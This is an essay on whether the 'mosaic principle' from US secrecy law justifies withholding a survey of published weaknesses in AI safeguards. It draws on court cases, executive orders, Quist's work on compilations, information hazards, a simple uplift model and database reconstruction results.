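# The mosaic principle in publishing dual-use AI safety research, and when withholding a synthesis is justified

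## What is the mosaic principle?

The mosaic principle is the claim that individually harmless items may warrant restriction as a set because together they reveal something harmful. The name comes from American law on state secrets, where judges and officials have used the reasoning since the 1970s to keep intelligence material from the public. The principle appears to apply equally well to AI safety research, since much of that literature describes how protective measures fail, and authors often gather these failures into surveys and taxonomies.

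Suppose a researcher has written such a survey, covering published weaknesses in AI safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop people from using their systems for harm). She took every entry from a public source, sorted the weaknesses by cause and put the most serious first. Before she posts the survey, a colleague reads the draft and asks her not to release it, though he has no complaint about any single entry. He worries that someone bent on misuse would otherwise have to read two hundred papers to learn what she lays out in thirty pages, and that some of the links she draws between papers appear in none of them.

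She can reply that she has disclosed nothing, since anyone can look up the same information. The colleague's argument borrows from American secrecy law, where disputes like this have arisen for half a century.

### From a court opinion to an executive order

After resigning from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1969, Victor Marchetti offered publishers an article about his experiences and the outline of a book. The government sued to make him submit his writing for review, relying on the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) upheld the agreement but limited the order to classified information that had not already become public. He wrote that judges should not review whether the CIA had classified an item correctly, because the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, and what "may seem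 trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the scene.

Haynsworth argued that judges are not competent to tell which facts are harmless, because they lack the rest of the picture. He did not claim that harmless facts become dangerous when somebody collects them. Craven, one of the other two judges, would not go as far as Haynsworth. He would have presumed that officials were right, but he rejected a flat rule that courts may never look. Haynsworth accepted that if classified information had become public, Marchetti had as much right as anyone to republish it. He did not count rumour and speculation as prior disclosure, though, because a former official who confirms a rumour adds something to it. An AI company's employee who writes a survey could raise a similar problem if, by including a rumoured weakness, she confirmed to readers that the rumour was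 true.

The image of the mosaic came six years later, in a lawsuit against intelligence officials by twenty-seven individuals and organisations that had opposed the war in Vietnam. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the agency to say whether it had acquired the messages, and argued that a simple yes or no would not reveal which circuits it monitored or how.

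Judge Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*, called this argument naive. The plaintiffs and the foreign organisations they had dealt with would know which circuits had carried their messages. A foreign government that had communicated with several of the plaintiffs could start to work out which circuits the NSA was watching once it learned whose messages the agency had acquired and whose it had not. The pattern of answers would reveal much more than any single answer. Robb wrote that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. Analysts fit together thousands of innocuous-looking pieces until they can see how the hidden whole must operate. He quoted Haynsworth's passage in support and let the government stay silent. The Department of Justice later used the name too, writing of the "jigsaw puzzle" or "mosaic" approach when it reported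 a 1982 ruling (then under appeal) that extended the reasoning from intelligence to medical privacy.

In both cases the government was trying to withhold a piece of information, whereas the researcher's colleague wants to withhold a synthesis of pieces that are all already public.

The rule closest to his request is in the executive orders that American presidents use to govern classification. A 1982 order let officials consider the damage an item might do "in the context of other information". Some classifiers took that phrase as permission to classify collections of unclassified items. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a study for the US Department of Energy, thought they had misread it. President George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13292* (2003) included an explicit clause on compilations, which left less room for argument. The Federation of American Scientists,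 a research group that follows government secrecy, quoted that clause when it reported on a dozen US Navy instructions of July 2008. The Navy had told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because of the volume of data on its networks and websites.

President Obama kept the clause word for word in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compiled information reveals "an additional association or relationship" that satisfies two conditions:

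1. The association or relationship itself meets the order's standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because it includes all the ordinary standards for classification. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The information must belong to one of the listed categories, which include the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure as well as scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also have reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage, so a general unease about seeing so much information in one place falls well short. The official may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

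The second condition applies to the researcher's draft. She might argue, for example, that four seemingly unrelated weaknesses in her survey all stem from one flaw in how developers train their systems. Her survey reveals an additional relationship in the order's sense if nobody has drawn that link before, but not if the link already appears in the discussion section of one of the four papers. In that case, this ground for restricting the survey is gone. A document could save an adversary months of reading and still fall outside section 1.7(e) if it reveals no relationship that was missing from its sources.

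Officials and critics have long disagreed about how far to trust this power. The Federation of American Scientists called classification by compilation disputed and prone to misuse, because it depends on even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. The legal scholar David Pozen has criticised the courts' use of mosaic reasoning at length.

*Executive Order 13526* appears to still be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, had the order's text on its website in June 2025, and no news of a revocation or replacement has appeared since. This is good evidence, but not an official statement of the order's current status.

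### Whom the rule binds

The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. An independent researcher's survey of public papers falls outside that scope, so no official could classify it under section 1.7(e), whatever it revealed. The order also excludes basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Quist notes that the separate legal regime for nuclear weapons information, by contrast, has no explicit requirement of government control. Nothing in the order gives an AI company, a journal or a worried colleague any power over the researcher's draft.

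A contract, however, can impose a legal duty. Marchetti had to submit his manuscripts because he had signed an agreement, and even then Haynsworth would not have enforced the secrecy oath against the disclosure of unclassified information. Similarly, an employee who has accepted an AI company's confidentiality terms may have a contractual duty to withhold a survey. For a company deciding what to do with its own research, or an author with no such contract, an appeal to the mosaic principle has no legal force. It offers a reason for a voluntary choice, and the strength of that reason depends on the argument behind it.

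People can also easily borrow the principle without its limits. An official who classifies a document under *Executive Order 13526* must set an end date for the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, with narrow exceptions for human sources and weapons design. People who hold the information may challenge the decision, and the agency may not retaliate against them. Officials may not classify information to hide an error, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. These last prohibitions matter in a commercial field, because a company that withholds a survey of weaknesses in its own products may have motives besides public safety. An informal request from a colleague has none of these protections unless somebody adds them. Even where the protections are law, they do not always work. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First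 Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper describes overclassification in the US government as rampant.

### The basic terms

A *dual-use finding* is a result that helps people prevent a harm and also helps people cause it. For example, if a test shows that a safety filter misses a certain class of requests, the developer can fix the gap and an attacker can try to exploit it. The life sciences have a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. A definition reproduced in the incubator Nonlinear's digest of writing on dangerous information limits it to research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that people could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety. Many findings about AI safeguards are dual-use in the wide sense, but it takes further argument to show that any one of them would meet a standard like the biologists'.

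In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is the published genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He distinguishes such specific data from general ideas, which can be hazardous even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. So the researcher could remove every technical detail from her survey and it could still be hazardous.

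Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but he declined to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. The colleague may therefore be right that the survey is an information hazard, but he would still have to show that it does more harm than good.

An *attention hazard* is the risk created when a publication points harmful actors to something already public. A survey that ranks known weaknesses by severity creates one if it shows an attacker where to begin. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a vast search, and anyone who singles out the most potent options shortens it. When *defenders* (the developers, evaluators, regulators and independent researchers who use findings to reduce harm) focus more closely on their worst vulnerabilities, their conclusions may therefore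 become more useful to an opponent.

So "it was already public" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Nonlinear makes the same point with the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible long before publicity set off a run of cases. This anecdote cannot be used to estimate how large an effect a technical survey would have. Bostrom also warns that secrecy can attract attention. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may conclude that the material is valuable, and Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book in Bostrom's view, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

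The colleague has conflated attention hazards with the mosaic principle, which is easy to do. His complaint that the survey condenses two hundred papers into thirty pages is about attention and saved effort, and it could hold even if the survey contained no new ideas. His complaint about links that appear in no earlier paper is the mosaic argument. The researcher could answer that argument by deleting the links, but the complaint about attention would remain.

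Whether she has added anything depends on whether she has written a compilation or a synthesis. In this report, a *compilation* is an orderly collection of existing items to which the compiler adds no expert judgement, such as an alphabetical list of every paper on AI safeguards from a given year. A *synthesis* adds expert judgement by selecting, ranking, connecting or evaluating existing results, as a review article does when it explains which of those papers' findings are reliable and which share a cause. The distinction comes from Quist, although he calls both kinds compilations and separates them by whether the compiler has added "substantive value". His examples of the first kind include a directory of a city's residents and a table of highway distances, which a clerk could prepare. His examples of the second include technical handbooks and scientific reviews, which require an expert.

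The executive order uses one word, "compilation", for both. In the researcher's draft, the bibliography is a compilation, while her grouping by cause and ranking by severity make the body of the survey a synthesis. Quist thought that only added substance, such as this grouping and ranking, could justify classifying a collection of unclassified items.

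## When do harmless parts make a harmful whole?

Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, wrote *Classification of Compilations of Information* to settle a disagreement among his fellow specialists. He argued that only what a compiler adds can justify classifying a collection of unclassified items. He supported this view with a principle about parts and wholes and a much less convincing piece of arithmetic.

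### The key-item argument

The principle comes from the Department of Energy, which forbids its classifiers to divide secret information so finely that every component, including the context, ends up unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces. If officials release every piece, anyone can reassemble the photograph, so they must withhold at least one *key item*, a part without which nobody can put the harmful whole together.

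His argument then runs as follows:

1. For any harmful whole, officials must keep at least one key item secret.
2. So if officials were right to release every part of a collection, the parts cannot add up to a harmful whole.
3. A compiler who adds no expert judgement contributes nothing beyond the parts.
4. So officials have no reason to classify a collection of rightly released parts to which the compiler has added nothing.

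So if such a collection is harmful, somebody earlier made the mistake of releasing a key item. Quist's example is a list of project titles. The Department of Defense had sometimes classified such lists, though each title was unclassified, because together the titles revealed trends in secret research. Quist replied that if the trends deserve protection, officials should classify the titles themselves. Otherwise an adversary can collect the titles and see the trends without obtaining the list.

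The argument is valid, but much depends on what it takes to release a part "rightly". Quist requires the official to consider every inference that a highly qualified reader in the field, who knows all the related public material, could draw from the part. Finding no harm in the part alone is not enough. So Quist accepts that facts can be dangerous in combination, but he thinks officials should deal with that danger when they release each item, rather than wait until somebody combines the items in one document.

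This is good advice for an institution that controls every item from the start, but nobody controlled the two hundred papers in our researcher's survey. Their authors worked in different places and published at different times, and few of them could have known what the others would find. If the colleague convinces her that the survey is dangerous, Quist's argument implies that somebody should have withheld one of the papers. That is little help now that all two hundred are online.

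Quist argues that if an adversary can collect the items independently, secrecy has drawbacks, protects nothing, and damages the credibility of the whole system, since people stop respecting restrictions that plainly cannot work. I think the point about credibility is right as far as it goes. The claim that secrecy protects nothing is less certain, because an adversary who can collect the items may still fail to find some of them or give up.

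The argument is most useful to an author who still has something unpublished. If her survey contains one new result that the dangerous whole requires, she can withhold that result and release the rest.

### Zero plus zero

Quist starts from the 1982 executive order, which set three levels of classification for three levels of damage. He assigns the release of one Confidential item a damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale. An unclassified item must then have a damage of 0, or officials would have classified it. The sum of any number of zeros is zero, so a collection of unclassified items does no damage.

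He notes in a footnote that this argument may fail if officials weigh risks against benefits before they classify anything. Several items might each add an independent risk but all provide the same benefit, so publishing them all would increase the total risk without increasing the total benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each describe a different weakness in AI safeguards, and that each creates 1 unit of risk. Each paper also teaches developers the same lesson about testing, which provides 3 units of benefit. Every paper passes when judged alone because its benefit exceeds its risk, but the ten together create 10 units of risk and still only 3 units of benefit.

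The exception in the footnote is the normal case. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the larger work on classification in which Quist later included his study, reports that classifiers generally balance risks against benefits, although the 1982 order did not require it. Quist calls this a sound approach and assumes it for the rest of the work, including the revised chapter on compilations. When officials balance this way, an unclassified item may still do some damage that they judged worth accepting, and these small damages can add up.

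But the footnote supports the colleague less than he might hope. In the example, the right decision was to publish one paper and hold back the other nine. If all ten have already been published, those 10 units of risk are already there, and the footnote does not show that a later survey would add more.

A second problem with the arithmetic is that Quist assumes the damage from a set of items is the sum of the damage from each. He does not raise this problem here, but elsewhere in the study he recognises that the assumption can be false. When he considers whether a hundred Confidential items should together count as Secret, he makes an exception for a hundred codes that all open the same computer system, because releasing all of them does hardly more damage than releasing one. This example shows that a set can be less harmful than the sum of its parts, but he also needed to ask whether a set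 can be more harmful.

### What an expert adds

Quist would let officials classify a review if what the reviewer adds to her sources is sensitive in itself, or if either the addition or the older material becomes sensitive once a reader connects the two. He presents this as the ordinary test for any document. The colleague should therefore look for danger in what the researcher wrote rather than in the two hundred papers she cites.

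Expert judgement can help a reader a lot even when it adds no new facts. One way technical information helps an adversary, according to Quist, is by showing which methods work and which do not. He cites a 1970s estimate for a warhead designed to attack hardened structures. The United States had spent about $10 million to develop it, and an adversary who knew which approach had succeeded could have done the same for about $2 million. A review that separates reliable methods from dead ends may save an adversary effort in a similar way, though the 80% reduction in the warhead example should not be applied to AI research.

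An addition can also be a connection between two harmless facts. Quist treats these cases in a separate chapter, *Classification of Associations of Information*. For example, off-the-shelf hardware is never secret in itself, but if a contractor's only product is a classified subsystem, news that the hardware was delivered to its factory may reveal how the subsystem works. During the Manhattan Project, specialists often travelled under assumed names because a visit from a known expert could show what a site was working on. Quist also mentions a document published under a false name because the real author's name would have made it classified. Similarly, a survey of a system's weaknesses might reveal more if it came from the company that built the system than if it came from an outsider.

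Quist insists that associations are a different subject from compilations, and his rule assumes that a collection contains no sensitive associations, which makes the rule easier to defend. Some classifiers objected that a collection can reveal a fact that no single item shows. Quist could answer that officials had missed an association and should have classified one of the items, so the two sides were partly arguing about labels. Whatever the connection is called, somebody has to check for it before concluding that a collection is harmless.

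### Five hundred silos

Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. Would a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 498 or 499? Quist takes this puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith, and neither of them says how many locations make a list classified.

He found a real rule with the same fault. Some guides for communications-security material left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" listing for a facility. One classifier might take that to mean 75% of the total, and another 99%. Users of the guides also had authority only to apply other people's decisions, but choosing a percentage meant making a new one.

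I do not think vagueness is a decisive objection. Even if the danger grows gradually with each location, officials could choose a limit of 100 and enforce it, much as governments choose speed limits. The more serious problem is that a limit on lists does not stop someone from collecting the locations one at a time.

A 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, has a better solution. Production and shipping records that were each too minor to matter could together reveal an important total, so the commission told its classifiers to keep enough records secret that nobody could assemble a revealing number of them. For the silos, this would mean releasing perhaps 23 locations and protecting the other 477. This is the key-item argument again, except that no particular silo is the key item, so officials can choose which ones to protect, provided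 they choose before the locations become public.

A complete list also contains a fact that none of its entries does, namely that there is no silo number 501. NASA's rule on compilations, *Combination, interrelation or compilation* (2008) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed officials to classify the fact that a collection was complete for its intended purpose. The researcher should be similarly careful about writing that her survey covers every known weakness in some safeguard, because an attacker who reads it learns where to stop looking, which no alphabetical list of papers would reveal.

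### Fifteen scientists for a year

The colleague's other complaint was that the survey saves an attacker months of reading. Quist considered an exception of this kind. Governments classify some technical data simply to make adversaries spend their own resources to get it. By the same reasoning, a government might classify a collection that took substantial effort to produce and would take an adversary about as much effort to reproduce.

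There was even a figure for "substantial". In August 1945, shortly after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the bomb. *Declassifying Classified Information*, another of Quist's chapters, sets out the tests for what the report could include. One test allowed the release of information that 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist knew of no other quantitative guidance on the question, and decades later he still thought 15 person-years was a suitable measure.

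The figure was only part of the test. The information also had to be useful to scientists or important for understanding the project, and competent scientists had to know it already or be able to work it out. Quist adds that the guideline assumes the scientific principles are known, so that only straightforward work remains.

He still rejected the exception, mainly because only expert effort counts in classifying technical data. A true compilation takes only clerical labour. If compiling the data took expertise, the compiler has added something, and officials can judge that addition. He also pointed to copyright and trade secret law, where the majority view is that the labour of gathering public facts earns no protection.

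The legal analogy is weak because copyright law exists to reward authors, and whether a compiler deserves a reward has little to do with whether her work would help an enemy. The distinction between expert and clerical effort is also less obvious than Quist suggests, because an adversary who has to pay fifty clerks for a year loses resources too. A better defence of the distinction would be that clerical labour is cheap and easy to hire, so making an adversary buy it hardly slows him down.

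That defence works well when the attacker is a state and less well when he is an individual. At half a day per paper, the two hundred papers would take an attacker 100 working days, which is under half a person-year and about 3% of the Manhattan Project's threshold. A foreign weapons programme could easily spare that time. Someone acting alone might well give up, unless an AI system can do the reading for him. So Quist may be right that effort alone should not justify government secrecy, and the colleague may still be right that saved effort matters for some of the people he worries about.

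### A five-step model

A simple model helps show when harmless parts make a harmful whole. Suppose that a harmful task has five necessary steps, each described publicly somewhere, and that a reader who searches for any one of them has a 50% chance of finding it. If the five searches are independent, the reader's chance of finding all five is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%.

Now suppose that an author gives him one of the steps. He has four left to find, so his chance rises to 6.25%. His *uplift*, the increase in his chance of completing the harmful task due to this help, is 3.1 percentage points. Each of the other steps would give him the same uplift on its own, so the five separate gains sum to 15.6 points. But giving him all five steps at once raises his chance from 3.1% to 100%, a gain of 96.9 points. Assessing the steps one by one misses more than 80 of those points.

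A cautious reviewer who approved anything with an uplift below 5 points would approve each step separately. If he then took five separate approvals as approval of the combination, he would make the mistake that the zero-plus-zero argument leads to.

The order of publication also matters. If five authors each reveal one step in turn, the first adds 3.1 percentage points to the reader's chance, the second 6.25, the third 12.5, the fourth 25 and the fifth 50. All the steps are equally necessary, but the last author adds sixteen times as much as the first. This fits Quist's demand that officials judge each item against everything already public. Any of the steps can be the key item here, since withholding it keeps the reader's chance at 50% or lower.

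The results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance without help | Gain from one step | Five single gains summed | Gain from all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, each found with probability 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1 points | 15.6 points | 96.9 points |
| Five necessary steps, each found with probability 0.95 | 77.4% | 4.1 points | 20.4 points | 22.6 points |
| Probability 0.5, and practical skill as a further factor of 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 9.7 points |
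| Any one of five methods is enough, each found with probability 0.5 | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 15.6 points | 3.1 points |

When the steps are easy to find, the whole adds little beyond its parts. The reader with a probability of 0.95 per step would probably have succeeded anyway, and the 22.6 points he gains from all five steps together are close to the 20.4 points he would gain in total from each step on its own. At a probability of 1, there is no uplift. Quist has this situation in mind when he argues that an adversary can compile the items himself.

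The need for practical skill, by contrast, shrinks the mosaic effect without removing it. If only one reader in ten could carry out the task even with complete instructions, the gain from all five steps would fall to 9.7 points, a tenth of its previous size. The whole would still be about six times the sum of the single gains.

At the opposite extreme, the reader can find none of the five steps without help. Even four steps leave him at 0%, because he still lacks the fifth, but all five take him to 100%. In this case zero plus zero does make something, so Quist's arithmetic is wrong. His key-item argument still holds, because withholding any single step would keep the reader at 0%.

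The bottom row of the table may matter most for surveys of AI safeguards. The mosaic argument applies only when the parts depend on one another. If an attacker needs only one weakness that works, and the survey lists five alternatives, he would very likely have found one of them on his own. The whole list then adds only 3.1 points, no more than a single entry would. Quist's hundred codes for one computer are an example. Before the colleague appeals to the mosaic principle, he should ask whether the survey's entries are steps in one task or different ways to do the same thing. A survey could contain some of each.

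The model's probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real survey. Real searches are also not independent, because papers cite one another. If finding one step always led the reader to the rest, he would succeed half the time without help, and the full set would add 50 points instead of 96.9. The model also assumes that he knows which five steps he needs. Someone facing two hundred papers may not, and a synthesis that identified the steps would add more than the table shows. Finally, the model assumes that he reads and understands whatever an author publishes, and that he tries only once.

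The model's most important omission is defenders. Someone who learns all five steps of an attack may need to block only one to stop it, so the feature that makes the whole useful to an attacker can also make it useful to a defender. The model is useful for seeing how uplift can behave, but not for judging whether any particular survey does more harm than good.

### Reconstruction in data privacy

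Privacy researchers have proved that answers which look harmless can combine into a serious disclosure. Suppose a hospital reports that 12 of its 100 patients have diabetes, and later that 11 of the 99 patients other than Ann have it. Each figure looks harmless, but anyone who sees both can infer that Ann has diabetes.

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed that one natural remedy, adding a small error to each answer, is not enough. They modelled a database as a list of *n* entries, each 0 or 1, such as whether each person has some disease. An outsider may choose any group of people and ask how many have a 1. The database returns the true count with an error added.

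The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The outsider asks about a large number of randomly chosen groups.
2. He treats each answer as a constraint, since the true count must lie within the maximum error of the reported one.
3. He uses a standard optimisation method to find values between 0 and 1 for all *n* people that satisfy every constraint at once.
4. He rounds each value to 0 or 1.

The rounded list will match the real database almost everywhere if the errors are small compared with the square root of *n*. If a list is wrong about a substantial share of the people, its count for a random group will typically differ from the true count by an amount on the order of the square root of *n*. Errors that small cannot hide the difference, so with enough questions some answer will rule the false list out. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so blurring each count by a handful of people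 would offer little protection against someone who could ask enough questions.

*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) restates the result with on the order of *n* log *n* random questions, a number that grows only slightly faster than the database itself. The custodian of the data can limit the questions or add more noise, but either makes the database less useful. According to Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, the noise needed would make the database almost useless unless the total number of questions stays well below the number of records.

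*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theorem does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, since many different databases may be compatible with the same published statistics. According to *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023), an attack's accuracy depends on the amount of noise, the number of questions and the size of the database. Publishing a few rounded tables may therefore be safe.

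This work led to *differential privacy*, a standard that allows each person's data to have only a small effect on what gets published. A number called epsilon sets the limit. If one person's record changes, the probability of any given output may change by a factor of at most *e*^epsilon, where *e* is about 2.718. An epsilon of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.11, so a reader can learn very little about anyone.

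Suppose that the custodian makes two such releases, with fresh noise for each. The probability of seeing both outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities, so the factors multiply and the epsilons add:

*e*^0.1 × *e*^0.1 = *e*^0.2

After fifty releases, the total epsilon could be as high as 5, which allows a factor of about 148. The real loss may be much lower, but the fifty releases together no longer carry any useful guarantee, even though each one reveals almost nothing.

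Quist's arithmetic is correct under this rule, since two releases with an epsilon of zero still have a total of zero. But a release with an epsilon of zero reveals nothing about the data. Each release also needs fresh noise. If one table contained a secret number scrambled with a random one, and another contained the random number, each could be worthless alone, but together they would reveal the secret.

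The mathematics shows that parts that each pass inspection can form a harmful whole, so the mosaic principle is coherent. It does not show that any particular survey of published research is such a whole, because nobody knows how to assign an epsilon to a paper about AI safeguards, and a research literature has no list of secret entries to reconstruct.

The privacy results also favour Quist on where to apply the control. Once the custodian has released too many accurate answers, the outsider can do the rest on his own computer, and a ban on collecting the answers in one document would hardly slow him down. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concludes that noise must grow with the number of outputs, or the custodian must fix that number in advance. A statistical office can do this because it holds all the data and knows what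 it has already released, but two hundred separately published papers have no such custodian.

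## How have governments and courts applied the principle?

A government agency, by contrast, holds its own records. American courts have often dealt with the mosaic principle in disputes over such records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request documents from federal agencies. An agency may refuse under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. If the requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal to a judge, who is supposed to decide the matter afresh.

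FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If an agency has classified none of the items, this duty seems to require it to release them all, which would defeat the mosaic principle. In the cases below, judges had to decide whether an agency could still withhold the items as a set.

### Titles, ratings, names and bulletins

Morton Halperin helped set up the system of memoranda through which the National Security Council (NSC) gathered advice for the president and recorded his decisions. After he left, he requested two lists with the number and title of every memorandum since January 1969. No such lists existed, so the NSC compiled them and then classified both as Secret. It had also classified some of the titles individually, and Halperin argued that he should at least receive the titles it had not.

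In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, officials conceded that releasing a few of the unclassified memorandum titles would do no damage. But they argued that the full lists, in sequence, would show which issues had worried the president and when, and how his government reacted to events. A foreign intelligence service could also use the lists to identify the documents most worth pursuing, which is an attention hazard. Halperin replied that anyone who drew conclusions from the lists would be misled, because the president made many decisions outside the memorandum system.

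Judge Oberdorfer ruled for the government. He said he could not "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still leave a list. He also declined to look at the lists, because nobody questioned the officials' good faith and he found their reasons plausible. But in a footnote he left Halperin free to seek the unclassified titles in scrambled order and edited form, if such a document ever existed. This suggests that much of the danger lay in the order of the titles, which no single title reveals.

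In July 1980, Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, asked the Army for the readiness ratings of 168 battalions and separate commands, which made up all of its major combat units. Each unit had four ratings, for personnel, training, equipment on hand and equipment readiness, so he requested 672 ratings in total. Since 1964, Army regulations had described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified.

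The D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, includes a general's explanation of what the numbers would reveal together:

1. A unit's overall rating is typically the same as the lowest of its four ratings.
2. The overall ratings of its units show the condition of a division.
3. The condition of every division shows the combat potential of the whole Army.

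The Army had published the formula for combining the ratings in one of its regulations. This is the most convincing mosaic of these cases because anyone can follow the inference. But the Army's rules had a flaw that was apparent from a single unit, without compiling data on 168. A unit's overall rating was at least Confidential, yet a reader could usually work it out from four numbers that the same rules left unclassified. By Quist's key-item argument, the Army should have protected at least one of the four. Two months after Taylor's request, it went further and issued a rule that made all of them at least Confidential.

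The trial judge had ruled for Taylor, partly because different people could get around the Army's argument by each requesting one unit's ratings. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision. It relied on a general who was confident that the Army would have noticed such a campaign early, and it gave the affidavits of three generals "the utmost deference". The Army's own regulations allowed officials to classify compilations only sparingly and with a written explanation attached, and there was no direct evidence that anyone had attached one. The court decided this did not matter because the Army had given Taylor its reasons in a letter.

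In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered records of research into controlling human behaviour, which the CIA had funded between 1953 and 1966 under the code name MKULTRA. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. Some researchers secretly gave people drugs such as LSD, and at least two people died as a result of the experiments. John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, asked the CIA who had done the work. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, along with the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to disclosure. It withheld the names of 21 institutions and all the researchers.

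In this case, the pieces together could reveal a person's identity. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that someone who knew about MKULTRA, and learned that a certain university had taken part, could often deduce which of its scientists were involved. Chief Justice Burger added that even public material can be revealing once people know who is reading it. For example, if the CIA subscribed to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe, news of the subscription could ruin the journal's value as a source. According to the Department of Justice, a trial judge in 2017 similarly found it reasonable that releasing printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, could reveal national security information not evident from the documents in isolation.

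In *Sims*, the CIA used another exemption instead of Exemption 1, together with a statute that made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but objected to the Court's broad reading of that statute. Under Exemption 1, an agency has to follow a published executive order, and judges can check whether it did. The Department of Justice noted that the CIA had declassified the information years earlier, which may explain why the agency chose the other exemption.

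In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the Third Circuit accepted the mosaic principle but refused to let the government win without further evidence. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted the Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins. These were fortnightly lists of classified and restricted research reports, but the individual entries were not classified. The Department argued that a reader of all the entries could infer the direction of American weapons research. It said that a subject's disappearance from the bulletins would also be informative, because it meant researchers had either abandoned the subject or come so close to completing the work that the reports were now Top Secret. A hostile government could not tell which, but it would know where to direct its spies.

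The Committee did not dispute the general theory. Judge Becker nevertheless tried to work out what the theory covered, and found three separate problems:

1. The order of the reports might reveal something. In that case, the Department could delete the dates.
2. There might be so many entries that a reader could guess the whole picture, as with a jigsaw puzzle that lacks a few pieces. Becker left it to the Department to judge how many entries were too many.
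3. A reader might draw inferences from reports on related topics. How much he could infer would depend on what each entry contained, so deleting the summaries might be enough.

The parties disagreed about how many entries had summaries. The Committee's expert had read four of the 26 bulletins from 1983 and found very few summaries. A Department official reported summaries for 9,083 of 12,334 entries, or about 74%, but his figures came from a computer file that changed periodically, because his office had kept no copies of the bulletins. The expert also claimed that many of the entries were in a catalogue that anyone could read in a public library. Becker sent the case back for the trial judge to settle these questions.

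Judge Garth dissented, arguing that if the titles alone were revealing enough to withhold, the number of summaries was irrelevant. He had a point, because Becker admitted that the court might have to defer to the Department even if most entries had no summaries. But Becker had found a way to test a mosaic claim without claiming expertise in national security. A judge may not know what a foreign analyst could infer from a bulletin, but can check what it contains and whether a library has the same material. The Third Circuit noted that if the entries appeared in the public catalogue in exactly the same form and arrangement, there might be no problem.

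### A fact about the world and a reason for secrecy

In 1956, the Coolidge Committee, which reviewed classification for the Secretary of Defense, objected to classifying compilations of unclassified information. Courts did not consider the practice until much later.

People can share that objection without denying that facts combine. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) separates the principle as a description from its use as an argument. Hardly anyone disputes that insignificant information may become significant when combined with other information. The principle becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify withholding records, collecting information that citizens would rather keep private, or silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak. In *United States v. Progressive*, for example, the government used it to try to stop a magazine from publishing an article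 about the hydrogen bomb.

An official who accepts the description still has to decide whether to release a particular document. To justify withholding it, the official would also need reason to think that it helps complete a harmful picture, that an adversary does not already have that picture, and that the harm outweighs the public's interest in reading the document.

In his summary of his 2005 *Yale Law Journal* note, David Pozen calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces the summary.

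Suppose an agency refuses to release a hotel bill because a foreign analyst might combine it with other facts and identify a spy. The agency could make the same argument about almost any document it holds. The requester cannot show that the other facts do not exist, because he does not know what the analyst has or what the agency is hiding. He also cannot argue that the bill is trivial, because under the theory, trivial items are the ones people underestimate. If the agency is wrong, it will probably never find out, because withholding the bill produces no evidence that releasing it would have been harmless.

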